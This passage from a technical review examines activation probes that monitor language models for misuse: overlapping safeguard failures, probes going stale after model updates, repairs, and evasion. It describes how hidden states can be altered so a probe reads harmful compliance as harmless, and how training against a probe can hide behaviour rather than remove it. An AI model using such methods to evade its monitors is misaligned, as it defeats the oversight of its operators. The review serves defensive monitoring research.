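But those different mistakes may be false alarms. Suppose each detector needs a threshold of 3 to keep false alarms rare, and an attack scores 2.5 on both, so both miss it. The harmless texts that cause false alarms score 3.5 on one detector and 0 on the other. If the operator averages the two scores, those texts get 1.75 and the attack still gets 2.5, so a threshold of 2 catches the attack without flagging the harmless texts. Anthropic's combination did improve results on this test, but the improvement doesn't show how much the two detectors' misses overlapped.

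The same reasoning applies to the cascades from 2025 that did slightly better than their own second stage. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the improvement to uncorrelated errors, which let the first stage remove false alarms. They inferred this from the cascades' performance and didn't measure how much the two stages' errors overlap.

Suppose the second stage of a cascade, used alone, catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts. The first stage forwards 99% of attacks and 30% of harmless prompts to it, and the two stages' errors are independent. The cascade then catches 89% of attacks but flags only 0.3% of harmless prompts. The operator can lower the second stage's threshold until the cascade also flags 1% of harmless prompts. If the second stage alone would catch 95% of attacks at that threshold, the cascade catches 94%, up from the original 90%.

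If this explanation is right, the result is evidence about false alarms but only weak evidence about shared misses. The effect may also be larger on this test than in deployment, because many of the harmless prompts merely sound dangerous, which gave the first stage many false alarms to remove. The effect doesn't seem specific to probes, since the cascades in the study also used small language models and a retrained final layer as first stages. The second stage was a retrained copy of the largest model, whose hidden states the probes read, so sharing an underlying model didn't prevent useful differences between the detectors, at least on harmless prompts.

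### Overlap across larger sets of safeguards

Studies that count failures directly find that overlap is common. Yang summarises a test of seven layered safeguards on one open model, two of which were probes on hidden states. All fifteen pairs for which a correlation exists had a positive φ, ranging from 0.30 to 0.75, and more attacks got past all the safeguards than would be expected if the safeguards failed independently. Almost all of this association disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty. This suggests that the safeguards failed together mostly because some attacks were hard for all of them, and that they shared few specific weaknesses.

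Even a direct correlation can understate shared weaknesses, because automated attacks succeed partly by luck. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their attacks on each of six safeguards on a model with stronger refusals, and found test–retest reliabilities of only 0.31 to 0.47. With results this inconsistent, two safeguards with identical weaknesses could appear only moderately correlated.

They also point out that these correlations become uninformative for strong safeguards, because a correlation is undefined if a safeguard never fails and unstable if it fails only a few times. One guard model blocked 96% of the attacks in their first test, and its correlations with the other safeguards fell towards zero only because it had so few failures to compare.

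The 1.4% miss rate of Anthropic's probe approximates how often it misses attacks that the model complied with, but it also doesn't show how often the external Haiku classifier misses the same attacks as the probe. Cunningham and colleagues could calculate that from their existing scores by counting how many of the probe's hundred or so misses the classifier caught at its own threshold. If the classifier also missed half of 100 such cases, the 95% interval would run from about 40% to 60%. That is wide, but far more informative about shared misses than a rank correlation over all 7,000 exchanges.

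## What happens to a probe when the representations it reads are changed?

Developers train a probe on the hidden states of one version of one model. If those states change, the probe may still work, or it may miss more attacks or raise more false alarms. The operator can't be sure without retesting it. An ordinary model update can change the hidden states by accident, and someone with enough access to the model could do so deliberately.

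### One direction among thousands

A linear probe reduces each hidden state to a single number, its position along the direction w. In a model of width 4,096, that leaves 4,095 independent directions at right angles to w. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) points out that a hidden state can move along any of them without changing the score.

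This is a weakness only if the same behaviour can come from states with different scores. If the model complied with harmful requests only when the state lay far along w, hiding from the probe would also remove the behaviour. But suppose that compliance also depends on a direction v at right angles to w:

compliance = 0.6 × (position along w) + 0.8 × (position along v)

A state at 5 along w and 5 along v has a compliance of 7 and a probe score of 5. A state at −1 along w and 9.5 along v has the same compliance but a probe score of −1. With a threshold of 0, the probe flags only the first state, although the model would behave the same way in both.

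Misuse may well resemble this second case, because a model could use the chemistry of a toxin without representing it as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction that affects how small models judge a request, but they didn't show that a useful answer depends on it.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that researchers with deep access to a model changed its hidden states so that a fixed probe classified them as harmless, while the model kept complying with harmful requests. A model therefore doesn't always need the direction a probe reads in order to comply. This matters less for an attacker who can only send text, because they have to find words that produce such a state, and for some requests those words may not exist.

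### Who can change the hidden states?

A user limited to sending text can influence the hidden states only through the model's existing weights. The user never sees the probe's score, but if the probe can block replies, each refusal gives some feedback.

Cunningham and colleagues warned in 2025 that a probe might be less robust to attack than a separate classifier, partly because it reads the activations of the model under attack. An attacker who rewords a request to change how that model processes it also changes what the probe reads. A separate classifier has its own weights, so the same wording has to mislead a second network. In Anthropic's later red-teaming, testers attacked the probe together with an external classifier, so the results can't show how the probe would perform alone.

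Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more pessimistic. They write that their techniques do not much reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite work arguing that such a reduction is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible to achieve. They present probes as a supplement to other defences, including measures aimed at users instead of single prompts. Their detectors also missed some published jailbreaks that nobody had adapted to evade them. Of the 16 probes and prompted models in their main comparison, only one missed less than 1% of these jailbreaks, and it flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

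A customer who can fine-tune the model has more influence, because training changes the weights and so can change both the refusals and the hidden states. But the provider still runs the probe and can test each customised model on known attacks before serving it. Youstra and colleagues built a probe for customised models that did well on enciphered requests, but nobody in that study was trying to evade it.

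Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the probe, because the probe is a separate piece of software. Probes can therefore protect a model that a company hosts, including an open one, but not a copy that an attacker runs.

The developer has the most access and normally wants the probe to work, but also changes the model most often, by training it further, compressing it or replacing it with a successor. Any of these changes can shift the hidden states as a side effect.

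### When an update makes a probe stale

Fine-tuning a model often makes an existing probe less accurate, but compressing the model rarely does. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then froze the probes and updated the models in twelve ways. Some updates quantized the model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. The others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

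Of the 840 tests on quantized models, only 1.9% showed a fall of 0.05 or more in the probe's AUROC, and no probe became unusable, which Duan defined as an AUROC below 0.70. After fine-tuning, 43% to 54% of probes lost at least 0.05, depending on the type of fine-tuning, and about 14% became unusable. The worst results came from fine-tuning a model that had already been quantized, even though that form of quantization did little harm by itself.

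The effect also depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. The rates below cover all twelve updates, including quantization.

| Target of the probe | Median AUC before the update | Lost at least 0.05 | Became unusable | Median change in catch rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 36% | 4% | −10 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21% | 4% | −12 points |
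| Personal information | 0.848 | 57% | 28% | −7 points |
| Requests a model should refuse | 0.993 | 8% | 0% | −3 points |

Probes for personal information account for more than three-quarters of the unusable cases. They started with the lowest AUC, so a smaller drop could make them unusable. For harmful requests, Duan's counts imply that fine-tuning lowered the AUC of at least half of the probes by 0.05 or more but made only about 6% unusable.

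"Usable" overstates how well some of the other probes worked. For probes that detect harmful requests, the median loss in AUC over all the updates was only 0.024, but the median drop in the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate was 10 percentage points, which an operator would notice much more.

Probes that read replies may be more vulnerable to changed representations than probes that read prompts. In a check of 12 cases, AUC fell by 0.082 for reply probes and 0.030 for prompt probes. This is a concern for exchange classifiers such as Anthropic's, though 12 cases are too few to estimate how large the difference usually is.

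Duan's 2,520 tests are far from independent because they cover two models and three kinds of fine-tuning data, repeated over six layers and five versions of each probe. They are good evidence that staleness is common in these models, but they don't give a reliable rate for larger ones.

### Can an old probe guard a new model?

Larger changes to a model don't necessarily do more damage to a probe. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which have learned to predict text but not to act as assistants. The training data were 450 prompts from XSTest, which contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

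In each model, Tsatsos measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. The table shows how far this direction rotated and how much the old probe's AUC changed.

| Base model (probe's AUC) | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: change in AUC | Chat: rotation | Chat: change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (0.878) | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (0.908) | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
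| Qwen2.5 14B (0.899) | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5 32B (0.931) | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

A rotation of 35 degrees sounds serious, but geometry predicts only a modest loss. Let d′ be the distance between the average scores of unsafe and safe prompts, divided by the spread of scores within each group. If both groups form round clouds of equal size, then

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

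where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An old probe that lies at an angle θ to the new direction keeps a share cos θ of the separation:

d′ for the old probe = d′ for a new probe × cos θ

If a new probe would have an AUC of 0.93 (a d′ of 2.09), then after a 35-degree rotation the old probe would keep 82% of that d′, or 1.71, and have an AUC of 0.89. Even at 60 degrees, its AUC would be 0.77. AUC again makes the loss look small. Under the same assumptions, with the threshold reset to give 1% false positives, the 35-degree rotation would cut the share of attacks caught from 41% to 27%.

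The probes did better than this formula predicts. On the distilled models they kept 88% to 98% of the separation, compared with the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probes don't read. The successors were also slightly easier to classify, which helped offset the loss. Retraining the probe on each successor would have raised its AUC by only 0.006 to 0.033.

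Rotation doesn't seem specific to safety either. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. Some training hardly changes the hidden states. In a preliminary check, models trained only by reinforcement learning had hidden states with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to those of their base models.

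Thresholds caused much more trouble than rotation. On a second dataset, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. When applied to the distilled models with the same threshold, they flagged 38% to 68%. A developer who checked only the AUC might reuse the probe and turn away many more legitimate users. Resetting the threshold on one dataset may not be enough, because a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% in the second dataset.

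Oddly, Duan found that light fine-tuning often damaged probes, while Tsatsos found little damage from much heavier training. The choice of data may explain part of the difference, because Duan's most stable probe, the one for requests that a model should refuse, also used XSTest. Tsatsos chose the best layer by experiment and averaged the last eight tokens, while Duan tested six fixed layers and read a single token. Averages can also hide individual failures, which Duan counted separately. The angle of rotation poorly predicted how well a probe would transfer, so a developer has to measure the old probe's accuracy on the new model directly.

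### Repairing a stale probe

Retraining works well when the hidden states still contain the signal. In 42 of Duan's cases, a new probe trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy, because the fine-tuning had mostly moved the information rather than erased it.

Duan also tested a repair that needs no new labels. The developer runs the same ordinary prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that maps each new hidden state h to the corresponding old one. The old probe then scores the mapped state:

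score = w · (A h) + b

Applying the probe to the mapped state Ah gives w · (Ah) + b, which equals (Aᵀw) · h + b, so the developer can fold the matrix into the probe's weights without adding computation when the probe runs. The method repaired all 111 stale probes in the test. Duan used a lenient criterion, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUC, but the actual recovery was much better. Probes for harmful requests returned to an AUC of 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the updates. The repair failed, as expected, when Duan deliberately mismatched the old and new states.

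A developer with many probes may want to know which to retest first after a model update. Duan trained a predictor on measurements available before an update, and it ranked probes by risk better than simple averages did, even for kinds of update it hadn't been trained on. Its advantage was only slight for an unfamiliar model.

Another approach is to build the probe so that it depends less on the model's own coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by its similarity to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. They join the hidden states from every layer into one vector g and measure its angle to each anchor's vector:

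r_i = arccos( g(x) · g(a_i) / (|g(x)| |g(a_i)|) )

The probe reads the list of angles r_1 to r_k instead of the hidden states. An update that rotated the whole space would change every hidden state but none of the angles. The list also has the same length for every model, so a probe trained on one model can run on another with a different width or number of layers.

After fine-tuning on refusal data, these anchored probes kept their accuracy better than standard ones did on two Qwen2.5 models. Transfer between different models was less reliable. On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless exchanges, an anchored probe had an AUROC of 94.9 out of 100 on the model it was trained on and 86.4 on other models in the same pool. On three models from outside the pool, its AUROC ranged from 57.5 to 79.2, where 50 is chance. These figures are uncertain because at most 4.8% of the newer models'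 replies were unsafe. The losses from transfer were also larger when Bakker and Louizos fixed the false positive rate at 10%. An anchored probe therefore seems more useful for keeping accuracy after a model is updated than for avoiding the need to train a probe on a new model family.

It also takes more computation. Comparing a token with the 600 anchors used for safety monitoring takes about 600 times as many operations as an all-layer linear probe. For Gemma 3 27B, that is about 400 million operations per token, a small but no longer negligible 0.7% of what the model itself needs.

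These repairs address accidental changes. If someone had deliberately trained the model to represent harmful requests as it does harmless ones, mapping its internal states back to the old ones or measuring angles to ordinary examples might still not reveal the harmful requests.

### Making deliberate hiding harder

Reading every layer made Anthropic's probe more accurate, but Cunningham and colleagues tested this on recorded attacks that weren't aimed at the probe, so it may not make hiding misuse from the probe any harder. An all-layer linear probe still combines the activations into one score, so it reads only one direction in a much larger space.

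Using several probes at once has a similar limit. The study of training against probes compared a single linear probe with a set of 16 nonlinear probes that raised an alarm if any one of them did. Harmful behaviour stayed high with either design when the researchers kept the probes fixed. More probes may still help against users who only send text, but the comparison didn't test this.

Adversarial training would add attacks that beat the probe to its training examples, and repeat this as attackers adapt. There is little direct evidence on how well this works for misuse probes. Even without an adaptive attacker, training on misspelled messages or on conversations that slowly turn malicious didn't eliminate a probe's errors on such inputs. An attacker who adapts to each new version could presumably cause more errors than a fixed set of examples. Some methods adversarially train the protected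 model instead, by disturbing its hidden states, but they risk side effects on its other abilities.

Developers can also keep probe scores out of the protected model's training objective. A model trained to lower a probe's score can do so by behaving better or by representing the same behaviour differently. If it does the latter, the model is still harmful and the probe no longer detects the harm. The score could also influence training indirectly, for instance if the developer chose between candidate models by how rarely they set off the probe.

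A strict ban on training against probes may be unnecessary. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found that training a model against probes, while repeatedly refitting them as the model changed, made it comply less with harmful requests, with little loss of general ability. One of the models was a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been removed. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, treating "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish, so in this case the training changed the model's answer as well as the representations the probe reads.

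New probes trained after this process had an AUROC comparable to probes on the original model, so the developer could still monitor the model. The experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A comparable AUROC also doesn't guarantee the same catch rate at a strict threshold. A developer who tried this would need to train and test a new probe for deployment, since low scores from the old one would no longer be good evidence of harmlessness.

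A second detector gives more independent protection if it doesn't read the protected model's hidden states. An external classifier has its own weights, so fine-tuning the protected model can't make it outdated in the way it can a probe, although the classifier may have to judge unfamiliar kinds of reply. Anthropic's self-assessment wouldn't provide this independence, because it runs on the protected model itself. Both companies report gains from combining a probe with a language model, but Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars overlap in most of the settings they tested.

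In a cascade, the external classifier receives only what the probe escalates, so it adds very little protection if an attacker evades the probe or a model update makes the probe outdated.

An operator could look for such failures by sending a random sample of the traffic the probe clears to the classifier. If the classifier uses 25% as much compute as the protected model, sampling 1% of traffic adds only 0.25%. But if a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are misuse, the sample would include only about one misuse request a day, so it might take weeks to notice that the probe was missing more. Running recorded attacks through each new version would show before release whether the probe had become less accurate, at least for known types of attack. Sending all traffic to the classifier would end the dependence on the probe but lose nearly all of the compute savings.
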